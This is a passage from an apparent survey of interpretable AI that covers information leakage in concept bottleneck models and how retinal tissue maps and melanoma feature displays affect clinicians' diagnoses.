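Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can occur even when the concepts are useless for the task. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", which were therefore absent from every picture. They then trained a predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It was right 69% of the time, while a predictor given only the true concepts would have had to guess and would have been right 50% of the time.

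The encoder had finished training before the predictor began, so it was not trained to encode whether a number was odd or even. The scores still contained this information because a score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". A nine may look more like a four than a zero does, and so get a slightly higher score, although "not a four" is correct for both. The two scores followed the main way the pictures differed, and that one dimension was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

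Missing concepts make the problem worse. In a second experiment, the label depended on three independent concepts, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model only two of them. They measured performance with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A network that received the true values of the two concepts reached 0.875. The concept model, whose encoder and predictor were trained together, reached 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The researchers also added an unnamed slot where the model could store the missing concept, but the slot did not reliably capture it, and the named scores still leaked information.

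Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, ran a similar test on the knee x-rays. They trained models with just one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck and compared them with a predictor that was given the true value of that concept. The predictor's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so they must have passed much more information than the concept's value through that single number.

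Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that joint training caused the leak and that sequential training, in which the encoder learns first, did about as well as the true concept. Their figures suggest that sequential training also leaks slightly, since its models had lower error than the true concept in nine of ten cases and equal error in the tenth. This fits the result with the digits. In the researchers' saliency maps, "wing pattern" responded to the whole bird, though they warned that such maps may not suit this purpose.

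In 2022, Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed to remedy this by rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) credits them, among others, with recognizing that leakage arises when the concepts do not fully determine the label, as is usual outside the laboratory.

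### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure of leakage is the difference in accuracy between a predictor trained on the model's scores and one trained on the true concepts. For the digits, the difference was 19 percentage points (69% versus 50%). But scores also contain mistakes, which lower accuracy and can conceal a leak. With all ten x-ray concepts, the predictor given the true values had an error of 0.16 grades, against 0.42 for the joint model. Judged by this measure alone, the joint model would seem not to leak.

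Newer measures use information theory. The entropy H(y) is the amount of uncertainty about the label y, and the mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two scores. Concepts-task leakage, for a concept with true value c and model score ĉ, is

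CTL = max(0, I(ĉ; y)/H(y) − I(c; y)/H(y))

Leakage is the share of the uncertainty about the label, H(y), that the score removes beyond what the true concept removes. If the two striped species are equally common, H(y) is one bit. The true concept removes none of it and the score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum.

Interconcept leakage compares two concepts, i and j:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

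This measure is above zero when the scores contain more information about each other than the true concepts do. For example, the "wing colour" and "beak shape" scores might be more closely correlated than wing colour and beak shape are in real birds. Parisini and colleagues average both measures over all the concepts.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, treat all the concepts together:

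I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the scores are known as well. The difference is the information about the label that the scores add to the true concepts. Mistakes in the scores can cancel out a leak in the other measures, but not in this one, because both of its terms take the true concepts as known.

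Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training two classifiers, so the result depends on how good the classifiers are. They tested the measure on artificial data in which they set the amount of leakage at 30 levels. The estimates followed the true amount in nearly every set-up, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

All these measures treat the concept labels as ground truth. If the labels record only whether a bird has stripes, a score that also reflects how bold the stripes are will count as leaking, even though a reader might think "striped chest" covers boldness. Under either reading, the reviewer still has a problem, because setting the score to 1 would erase the information about boldness.

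Parisini and colleagues checked their measures against the effect of correcting a model's scores. They replaced all the scores with the true values and recorded how far the model's accuracy fell below that of a predictor trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 for the bird photographs and 0.49 for a set of skin lesions. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, had correlations of 0.44 and −0.06 on the same two datasets. The shortfall is an imperfect standard. It is zero in the striped-chest example, because a predictor trained on the true concept would also have to guess.

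Models with the same accuracy on concepts and labels can still differ greatly, as two models from these experiments show. Both classified computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, with 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the label. They differed only in λ, the weight given to concept accuracy during training, which was 0.1 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the first model's label accuracy stayed at 100% and the second's fell to about 33%.

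### What makes a model leak

A low λ is one cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues found that raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it in models with graded scores. When λ was above about 10, some models stopped learning the label properly, and in others leakage rose again.

A second cause of leakage is that a score can hold more information than the concept requires. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a score between 0 and 1 can take many more. Models with unbounded scores leaked more than models with scores between 0 and 1, and raising λ helped them less.

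Missing concepts are a third cause of leakage. When the researchers removed some concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the input contains any detectable sign of spread, the model may learn to encode it in the score for tumour grade. A clinician who then corrects the grade also changes the model's information about spread.

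Leakage also depends on the predictor. A very flexible predictor can exploit tiny differences between scores, and Parisini and colleagues found that a predictor that is too simple also causes leakage. Suppose that a species has exactly one of two markings. No weighted sum of the two concepts can express that rule, so joint training tends to encode the species in the scores instead. In their experiments, labels that a weighted sum could not express led to more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

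Developers often choose a weighted sum because people can read its weights, but this choice may make the scores less readable. That could also explain why corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues gave their x-ray model a weighted sum.

### Making the scores carry less

Almudévar and colleagues think the design itself is at fault. Training rewards a score for containing enough information to recover its concept but does not penalise it for containing more, so a score from which one could reconstruct the entire photograph would satisfy the requirement perfectly. In that sense there is no bottleneck, because each labelled score can carry an unknown amount of information.

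The minimal concept bottleneck model addresses this by penalising, during training, any information in a score that the concept label could not have predicted. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, and added random noise blurs small differences. It would pull the scores of the two striped species towards the same value. A setting called γ controls the strength of the pull.

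To test it, the researchers withheld some of the properties describing each image. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed beyond what the true concepts could. In one dataset, the task was to name an object's shape, and the concepts described other aspects of the scene. In another, the bird photographs, they withheld about half of the attribute groups.

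| Model | Objects: withheld information found in scores | Objects: accuracy | Birds: withheld information found in scores | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| With weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| With medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| With strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

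For the objects, the concepts contain little information about shape, and a model limited to them gets about a quarter of the answers right. The standard concept bottleneck model got 99.9%, so nearly all of its success came from information that its concept names did not describe. For the birds, the concepts are more informative, the leak was much smaller, and reducing it lowered accuracy much less. The penalty barely affected the accuracy of the concept scores.

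Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against their method, because the concepts never justified that accuracy. That is fair if the purpose is to explain the decision, but a hospital would still have to accept more wrong answers. A weak or medium penalty seems the better compromise, since those models also gained the most from simulated corrections, while standard concept models sometimes made more errors as the number of corrections grew.

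#### Rounded scores

Rounding the scores is a cruder way to do this. Both 0.9 and 0.8 become 1, so the predictor can no longer distinguish the striped species. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage close to zero in models with rounded scores and two independently trained parts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the label, accuracy was high with graded scores and fell to about 50% with rounded ones.

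Rounding lowers accuracy about as much as a strong penalty does. In the tests by Almudévar and colleagues, a rounded model that also learns how concepts depend on one another scored 24.2% on the objects and 75.5% on the birds. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, so a score of 0.51 counts as much as 0.99. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* recovers some of this uncertainty by running the encoder many times with random parts switched off, rounding the results each time and averaging them. Concepts whose rounded values vary between runs are then treated as uncertain, and the predictor still does not receive the fine detail of the scores.

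Even when concept scores are rounded, a predictor's accuracy doesn't prove that the concept names matter. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the digit images. A predictor can therefore do well with a long list of rounded concepts because their combined values encode information about the image.

### Giving the extra information its own channel

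Some designs openly give the predictor information beyond the concept scores. A hybrid model does this by adding unnamed numbers to the bottleneck, which recovers the accuracy that would be lost to missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues point out that the predictor may then rely so heavily on the unnamed numbers that the model becomes an ordinary network that also displays concept scores.

Concept embedding models give the predictor a list of numbers for each concept instead of a single score. The encoder produces two lists per concept, one to represent "present" and one to represent "absent", and the concept score determines how the model blends them. Training checks the score against the concept label but places no direct limit on what else the lists contain. In earlier experiments on the bird data, removing up to 90% of the concepts barely changed these models' accuracy. Parisini and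 colleagues take this as a sign that information about the final label, rather than about the concepts, explains the models' accuracy.

These models often respond well to corrections, but that doesn't necessarily show that the predictor uses the concepts as a person would. Training usually includes simulated corrections, in which a program selects the list that matches the true concept. A model can learn to put better information about the label into that list. A correct intervention then improves the answer partly because it gives the predictor this hidden information. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage. They found it on the bird data and one artificial dataset, but not on the three other datasets they tested.

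### Concepts supplied by other models

Labelling the concepts in thousands of images by hand is expensive, so many recent systems have other models do it. A language model lists concepts that might be useful for the task. A vision-language model, usually CLIP, then gives each image a graded score for how well it matches each concept, and a predictor learns to predict the label from these scores. Developers call these systems label-free because no person labels the concepts.

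This arrangement meets most of the conditions for leakage, since the scores are graded, the list of concepts is rarely complete, and the predictor learns from the scores rather than from true concept values. Parisini and colleagues expect label-free models to leak as other sequentially trained models do. Developers would also find leakage hard to check for, because all the measures described above need true concept labels, which these systems were built to do without.

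*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test that scrambles the concept values so that they no longer match their names. If a model depends on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should then drop to chance, which is 10% on a set of photographs with ten classes. An established label-free model stayed above chance. The paper says it "leaks strongly", because its predictor uses the fine detail of the scores to identify the class. To run the test, the researchers had to switch off a filter that would have rejected every scrambled concept. The result therefore shows that the predictor can classify photographs without meaningful concepts, but not that the names in a normal label-free model are wrong.

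Removing the leak may also be harder here. For one dataset, Almudévar and colleagues used attributes that the language model GPT-3 had suggested for ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles. They gave the models 64 of the 143 attributes and withheld the rest. The scores of a standard concept model reduced uncertainty about the withheld attributes by 18.5%. With the strongest penalty, the reduction was still 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%. The researchers say that removing the leak completely remains difficult on highly varied images.

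### The case for leakage

Since missing concepts are normal and strict models pay for them in accuracy, some researchers doubt that leakage should be eliminated at all. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that a useful model must be able to draw on information that its concepts lack. Otherwise a classifier whose list omits "scales" will never recognise reptiles reliably. The task is then to control the leakage so that corrections still work. He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions:

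- Sufficiency means that the part of the representation outside the concepts holds everything about the label that the image contains and the concepts don't. Formally, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where Y is the label, X the image, C the true concepts and R the remaining part.
- Localisation means that a concept's own contribution to the label sits in the part that a correction changes, and isn't copied elsewhere.

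To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that penalises any error the model makes on the label after a program replaces all the concept scores with their true values. Under certain assumptions, minimising this term achieves sufficiency. Localisation has no such guarantee, but he suggests that it tends to follow, because reading a concept from the place where the program has just written it is easier than storing a second copy elsewhere.

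He tested the idea on the bird data with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a concept model with independently trained parts, which leaks little. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. Large hybrid models had hardly responded to corrections without the extra term, but with it they improved steadily as the program corrected more concepts. This is strong evidence against the common claim that leakage necessarily makes corrections useless.

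#### When a reviewer corrects only some concepts

The extra training term considers only the case in which every concept is correct. Reviewers seldom get that far, as the sparrow experiment showed.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), examine what happens when only some concepts are corrected. They first prove that the two conditions don't guarantee that a correction will help, using an example that works roughly as follows. The true answer is C + 3U, where C is a named concept, U is an unnamed factor, and each is 0 or 1. The side channel records only whether the model's score for C equals U. The predictor computes U from the score and the side channel.

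Suppose that C is 1 and U is 0, but the model wrongly scores C as 0. The side channel records "same", so the predictor infers that U is 0 and outputs 0. The true answer is 1, so the output is off by 1. A reviewer then corrects C to 1. The side channel still records "same", so the predictor infers that U is also 1 and outputs 4, which is off by 3. The correction was right, but it changed the meaning of information that the reviewer could not see. In this example, localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency holds to any desired accuracy if errors in the concept are rare enough.

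Espinosa Zarlenga had already acknowledged that the conditions alone can't ensure useful corrections, because the result also depends on the predictor. Verghese and colleagues tested his training method more directly. They trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and had a program correct the concepts in 512 random orders. With his extra term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average prediction loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections, and the largest such increase averaged 0.0054. These changes are small, but a reviewer who stopped partway could still increase the loss by more than a complete set of corrections would reduce it.

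The researchers then added a second penalty, applied during training whenever one more true correction makes the prediction worse. This cut the average worst increase to 0.0004 and the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The program chose concepts at random and never misread one, so results for real reviewers could be better or worse.

#### What the display still leaves out

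Critics also claim that people can't understand a leaky model's decisions from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this can't be tested until someone specifies what understanding means. By the measures researchers normally use, his hybrid model does well. For each species, he compared the five concepts with the largest weights in the hybrid model's predictor with the top five in the independently trained model, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5. Without the extra training term, the hybrid model shared only 2.0.

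This shows that the concepts play a similar part in both models, but not that they account for the hybrid model's answers. Five hundred small weights can have a large combined effect, and the hybrid model's advantage of 26 percentage points came from information that the other model's concepts did not contain.

He also replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that no model can fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete. The first point is reasonable, and a reviewer may well prefer an accurate model with a partial display. The second does not hold for a model with rounded scores. That model's answer depends only on its concepts, so a reviewer can trace a wrong answer back to them, even though they may be a poor basis for naming a bird. With the hybrid model, a reviewer can confirm that all 22 concepts are correct and be unable to tell that the error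 lies in the other 500 numbers.

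## Tissue maps of the retina shown to optometrists

A segmentation map keeps the layout of the original image, unlike a list of concept scores, so a reviewer can check the map against the image for mistakes. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a diagnostic system that uses such a map as an intermediate step. The AI company DeepMind built it with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to decide how urgently patients with suspected retinal disease need to see a specialist.

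### From scan to map to referral

The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which resemble ultrasound but use near-infrared light instead of sound. A scan covers a block of tissue 6 mm across and 2.3 mm deep around the macula, the central part of the retina that provides sharp colour vision. Each scan consists of 128 cross-sections, which a clinician scrolls through.

One network turns the scan into a map by giving each point one of 15 labels. Twelve labels name parts of the eye or signs of disease, such as "intraretinal fluid", and three mark faults in the image, such as a blink. A second network receives only the map. It returns a probability for each of ten findings, including "normal", and for each of four referral decisions: urgent, semi-urgent, routine, or observation only.

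Ophthalmologists coloured in a few cross-sections from each of 877 scans to train the first network. The second network learned from the first network's maps of 14,884 scans, together with the patients' diagnoses and the correct referrals. This is the sequential training that Koh and colleagues described for concept models. The map also resembles rounded concept scores, because each point has a single label and no degree of certainty. But the second network receives about 4.5 million labelled points, and the outlines they form could still leak information.

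De Fauw and colleagues thought the two stages would help with review because clinicians also judge what is in a scan before deciding what to do about it. A clinician who sees the tissue map can also reject the diagnosis if the map is wrong. In one of their examples, part of a scan had a weak signal, and some copies of the first network marked a nonexistent hole in the macula.

A much larger failure occurred when the researchers ran the system on scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine. It chose the wrong referral for 46.6% of them. The new scans had higher contrast, and the first network mistook the unfamiliar detail for extra layers of retina. A clinician could have seen these spurious layers on the map, but not from the referral decision alone. After the researchers retrained the first network with 152 hand-labelled scans from the new machine and left the second network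 unchanged, the error rate fell to 3.4%. They did not test whether clinicians who have the map notice such failures.

### Accuracy with and without the map

Concept models often lose some accuracy by including a readable middle step, but the retinal map does not seem to have made referrals less accurate. In a test on 997 patients, the system chose the wrong referral for 5.5%. The best two of eight experts, also given only the scan, were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to go straight from the scan to the referral, and it had the same 5.5% error rate as the two-stage system. The two-stage system had a slight advantage in this comparison because it also trained on the hand-coloured cross-sections and averaged more predictions.

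In *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning*, Kaothanthong, Limwattanayingyong and colleagues (2023) found a benefit from segmenting the images first. They trained networks on 14,327 retinal images in seven classes. Average sensitivity, the share of each class that a network recognised, was 62.6% with plain images and 72.9% and 71.4% after two kinds of automatic segmentation. Overall accuracy rose much less, from 93.1% to 93.9% and 94.8%. The training labels were unreliable, because the researchers labelled every image of a diseased eye as diseased, even if that cross-section had missed the damage. One of the segmentation methods drew boundaries without naming what lay between them, so a reviewer would learn little from its output.

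The Moorfields map lost no accuracy, probably in part because its designers chose labels to distinguish all the diagnoses that matter for the referral. A map would do worse where the diagnosis depends on something the map doesn't record. De Fauw and colleagues mention inflammation, which is a matter of degree, and the nerve fibre layer, which matters in glaucoma.

### What a reader of the map cannot see

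The map shows where the first network found fluid or a membrane, but not how much of either would change the diagnosis. In the sparrow model that Bogani and colleagues built, each concept had a fixed weight that a reviewer could in principle look up. The second stage here is a deep network, with no fixed weight for each feature on the map. It also uses a coarser version of the map, with 43 cross-sections instead of 128, so a speck that a clinician sees on the screen may be barely visible in the version used for the diagnosis.

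The size of an abnormality matters because some retinal abnormalities are harmless when small. For example, De Fauw and colleagues note that a small epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of tissue on the inner surface of the retina, may be a normal feature of ageing. A correct map can therefore show a membrane in an eye whose correct diagnosis is "normal", and nothing on the screen explains the apparent contradiction.

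Parts of a scan can be so unclear that several labels are equally plausible, so De Fauw and colleagues trained five copies of the first network from different random starting points. The five maps agree where the image is clear and may differ where it is ambiguous, and comparing them offers reviewers some help. Five copies of the second network then assess each map, and the system averages the resulting 25 sets of probabilities.

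The researchers designed a viewer in which clinicians can switch between the five maps and see the probabilities for each. If the probability of a disease jumps whenever a map shows fluid in a particular spot, the clinician learns that the fluid is uncertain and that the diagnosis may depend on it. With the unfamiliar scanner, the five maps differed strongly, which would have been a warning in itself.

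The five maps can agree and still be wrong, because all five networks learned from the same hand-coloured examples, and people colour such examples differently. In *Unraveling the deep learning gearbox in optical coherence tomography image segmentation* (Maloca, Müller and colleagues, 2021), three people outlined the tissues in scans of healthy monkeys' eyes. Any two of them disagreed on an average of 2.02% of the points. A network trained on all three people's outlines differed from them by an average of 1.75%, because its outlines fell between theirs. Its map would look just as definite where the three people had disagreed as where they had agreed.

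### Thirty optometrists and thirty cases

In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024) tested how the Moorfields map affects people's diagnoses. They recruited 30 optometrists who worked at the hospital but had never used the system. Half had more experience in retinal clinics than the other half. All 30 assessed the same 30 cases and chose one of ten diagnoses for each.

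For every case, the optometrists had the patient's age, sex and visual acuity, a colour photograph of the retina and the full scan. For ten cases, they had nothing else. For another ten, they also had a bar chart of the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis and referral. For the remaining ten, they had both the bar chart and the tissue map, overlaid in colour on each cross-section. The cases with the bar chart but no map are the label-only baseline.

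The researchers chose cases that were difficult for the AI. In 40% of them its output was ambiguous, meaning it gave more than one diagnosis a high probability, and in 20% it was wrong. (In their analysis, they counted it as wrong in 30%, probably because some ambiguous outputs also favoured the wrong diagnosis.) They counted an answer as correct if it matched the diagnosis an ophthalmologist had made after examining the patient in person.

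| Presentation | Correct, all cases | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 242 of 300 (81%) | – | – |
| AI diagnosis | 224 of 300 (75%) | 199 of 210 (95%) | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| AI diagnosis and map | 204 of 300 (68%) | 174 of 210 (83%) | 30 of 90 (33%) |

The optometrists did best without the AI, which is unsurprising because so many of its outputs were wrong or ambiguous. The difference between no AI and the AI diagnosis was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was not significant when the researchers excluded three cases of epiretinal membrane. The further fall from 75% to 68% is more relevant here because it happened when the map was added, and it also had stronger statistical support (p = 0.011).

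The loss came entirely from cases that the AI had diagnosed correctly. Optometrists disagreed with 36 of its 210 correct diagnoses when they saw the map, compared with 11 when they saw the diagnosis alone, a significant change. On the cases where the AI was wrong, they gave five more correct answers with the map, which could easily be chance. Someone who accepted the AI's diagnosis every time would have scored 70%. The optometrists scored 75% with the diagnosis alone and 68% with the map.

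The map also did little to reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, 58 of 90 responses repeated its mistake without the map, and 53 of 90 did with it. Some of those optometrists might have made the same mistake without the AI, since its errors were probably on hard cases.

After each set of ten cases with AI support, the optometrists rated their trust in the AI's outputs. Their trust was significantly higher when they had the map, although they agreed with the AI's diagnosis less. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations had made people agree with the AI more often. One possible reason is that the optometrists trusted the map and used it to reach their own diagnosis. This is a guess, because Carmichael and colleagues ran the study remotely and could not observe how anyone reached a decision.

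The map had no significant effect on the optometrists' confidence in their own diagnoses. The more experienced half were more confident and trusted the AI less, but they were not significantly more accurate.

### Small marks and different diagnoses

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers compared cases matched across the three presentations. In one matched set, the correct diagnosis was "normal", which was also the AI's diagnosis. Of the 30 optometrists, 28 chose "normal" without the AI and 29 with its diagnosis. When they also had the map, only 23 did, and the other seven diagnosed an epiretinal membrane. The map coloured small areas of membrane. The matching scan without a map contained very similar bright areas, but no colour drew attention to them.

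The patients in another set had dry macular degeneration, in which tissue at the centre of the retina wastes away. In both presentations without the map, 29 optometrists diagnosed it correctly. With the map, 19 did, and 11 diagnosed the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow and can leak into the retina. The map marked pockets of fluid above the wasted tissue, near where a layer of the retina had lifted. Both can be signs of wet disease, but these pockets were pseudocysts, small dark spaces that can form over wasted tissue without a leak.

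This second mistake would matter in a clinic because, under the Moorfields scheme, wet disease requires an urgent referral, while dry disease of this kind is routine. Needless urgent referrals use up appointments that other patients need, but missing wet disease is the worse error because delay can lead to loss of sight.

The names of the labels probably contributed. De Fauw and colleagues define "intraretinal fluid" as a round or oval dark area within the retina. A pseudocyst fits that definition, which is based on appearance, but a reader who sees the word "fluid" may well think of a leaking vessel. Similarly, the people who prepared the training maps had instructions to mark every trace of membrane, whether or not it was clinically important.

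The second network had learned from clinicians' diagnoses which traces to disregard, but the optometrists saw the traces without that knowledge. The display was faithful in that the AI had computed its diagnosis from maps like the one on the screen, but it misled people because it did not show how much weight the AI gave to the evidence. Carmichael and colleagues conclude that designers need to distinguish what a system can detect from what is clinically significant, and to take care when showing users an intermediate stage.

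### Reasons for caution

The biggest weakness of the study is that each case always appeared in the same presentation, so the answers with and without the map concern different patients. A retina specialist confirmed that the cases were well matched, but with ten cases per presentation, one or two awkward scans can still change the result. The two sets described above account for 16 of the 25 correct answers lost on cases where the AI was right. Without them, accuracy on those cases falls from 94% to 88% instead of from 95% to 83%. If half of the optometrists had seen each scan with its map and the other half without it, the researchers could have separated the effect of the map from the effect of the scan.

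The standard for a correct answer is also debatable. Carmichael and colleagues accept that both "normal" and "epiretinal membrane" can be reasonable diagnoses when there is only a trace of membrane, and that even specialists could defend the alternative diagnosis in either set. Some of the apparent harm may therefore be disagreement about how much membrane justifies a diagnosis. Optometrists were still more likely to depart from the standard when the map had marked something, so the map probably did influence them, but it may not always have led them into error.

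The researchers selected cases on which the AI did badly, so the percentages don't predict performance in a clinic. The map hurt optometrists' performance when the AI was right, and the AI is right far more often in ordinary practice, so the map could do more harm in a clinic than in the study. But ordinary cases are usually clearer, which gives optometrists less reason to depart from a correct diagnosis. The study can't show which effect would be larger.

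The optometrists gave more correct answers on their first ten cases than on their last ten (p = 0.041), perhaps because they grew tired. Each presentation appeared first, second and third equally often, so tiredness alone can't explain why the map ranked last, although order affected some presentations more than others. Completion times ranged from 16 minutes to three hours, which suggests that some of the optometrists were also doing other things.

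Finally, the optometrists saw a single average of the five alternative maps, in a layout that nobody had validated. They couldn't tell whether all five networks had found fluid in a spot or only some of them. With the switchable viewer, the 11 people who diagnosed wet disease might have seen that the evidence for it was doubtful, if the maps disagreed there. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this particular display than against retinal maps in general.

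### Retinal maps in later studies

Kortuem, Zarranz-Ventura and colleagues (2026) tested segmentation on a different task in the multicentre RAZORBILL study, reported in *Impact of AI-enhanced three-dimensional OCT scans on disease activity assessment*. Reviewers judged from scans, with and without segmentation, whether wet macular degeneration was active in patients being treated for it. Segmentation made no significant difference to the detection of active disease (odds ratio 1.078, p = 0.229). Agreement between reviewers was about equally poor, at 0.416 with segmentation and 0.402 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

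RAZORBILL found no evidence that marking the tissues improves judgement, but it also didn't find the harm that Carmichael and colleagues found. The tasks differ too much to say why the results differed. The optometrists had to choose among ten diagnoses and had an AI diagnosis that could conflict with the map, while the RAZORBILL reviewers answered a single question.

Neither study let reviewers correct the map, although being able to make corrections was the main attraction of concept models. The systematic review *Integrating Human Expertise With Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models for Optical Coherence Tomography* (2025) found only nine suitable studies of retinal systems in which an AI drew the first version and clinicians then reviewed and corrected it. The studies had from 16 to 1,097 patients each.

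Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*, also tested the Moorfields system on scans from local optometry practices, but they did not test its map as an aid to reviewers. The system could process the scans of only 204 of 396 patients, partly because of unsuitable image sizes and formats. Among those 204, it recommended a referral for 96% of the people who needed one, but also for 80% of those who did not. It was more selective about urgent referrals, finding 74% of the urgent cases and correctly ruling out 90% of the rest.

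The fuller report, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, suggests a reason for the many unnecessary referrals. When the researchers judged the system by its own preset referral rules instead of by clinicians' decisions, every referral it recommended was justified. The clinicians had also considered the patient's history and preferences, which the system did not have. Like the optometrists, the system had difficulty telling which real findings required a hospital visit.

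In the same trial, hospital clinicians reviewed scans remotely for half the practices, without any tissue map. Only one of the 27 urgent referrals made this way was unnecessary, compared with 24 of 38 under the usual arrangements.

Segmentation can also measure disease. *Quantitative Analysis of OCT for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration Using Deep Learning* (2021) used the first Moorfields network on its own to quantify features of wet macular degeneration in the scans of patients starting treatment. A rule that people can read, based on measurements like these, can also replace the opaque second network.

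*Dual site external validation of artificial intelligence-enabled treatment monitoring* (2025) tested such a rule on 521 pairs of scans from consecutive visits to two English eye services. An AI system segmented the scans and checked whether fluid had increased between visits by more than 0.001 cubic millimetres within the retina and more than 0.002 beneath it. An independent reading centre provided the reference judgements. When the system classed the disease as stable, it was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% for clinicians' assessments in practice. When it classed the disease as active, it was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 41.5% for clinicians.

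The rule is short enough that a clinician who doubts the result can check the outline of the fluid and compare its volume with the threshold. The optometrists couldn't make that second check. Still, more than four in ten of the rule's warnings of active disease were false. The study compared the AI with clinicians working without it, so it doesn't show whether seeing the measurements would improve clinicians' decisions.

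## Melanoma features shown to dermatologists

The Moorfields map showed optometrists what the AI had found in a scan but not how much each finding mattered, and some mistook harmless marks for disease. A melanoma classifier from the German Cancer Research Center links its display to its diagnosis more simply. It names the features it finds in a skin lesion, outlines them on the image, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested it with 116 clinicians and found no significant gain in their accuracy over seeing the diagnosis alone. A later study with a modified classifier found a small gain.

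### What a heat map leaves out

Melanoma is a skin cancer that can look much like an ordinary mole, or nevus. Most attempts to explain AI diagnoses of skin cancer have used post hoc methods. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which 27 of the 29 studies did so. A common example is the saliency map, or heat map, which colours the parts of a photograph that most influenced the diagnosis.

Suppose a system diagnoses melanoma and its heat map highlights the lower left of the lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious streak there will probably assume the system detected it too, but the system may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area. If the area contains nothing suspicious, the dermatologist cannot tell what the system responded to. Chanda and colleagues call this the interpretability gap and worry that people fill it with whatever confirms their own view.

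Pen marks on the skin are a known problem for melanoma classifiers. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified classifier whose specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when the skin had surgical markings.

### From named features to a diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues compiled a list of features that dermatologists already use to tell melanomas from moles. Signs of melanoma include "grey patterns" and "white lines or white structureless area", while signs of a mole include "only one pattern and only one colour". Fourteen dermatologists then annotated 3,611 magnified photographs of 1,981 biopsied lesions, choosing the features that applied to each lesion and outlining them.

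The network learned to predict the features, and a fixed rule turns its predictions into a diagnosis. This is a concept bottleneck model whose predictor simply counts. Its training minimised

L = L_C + 10 L_A

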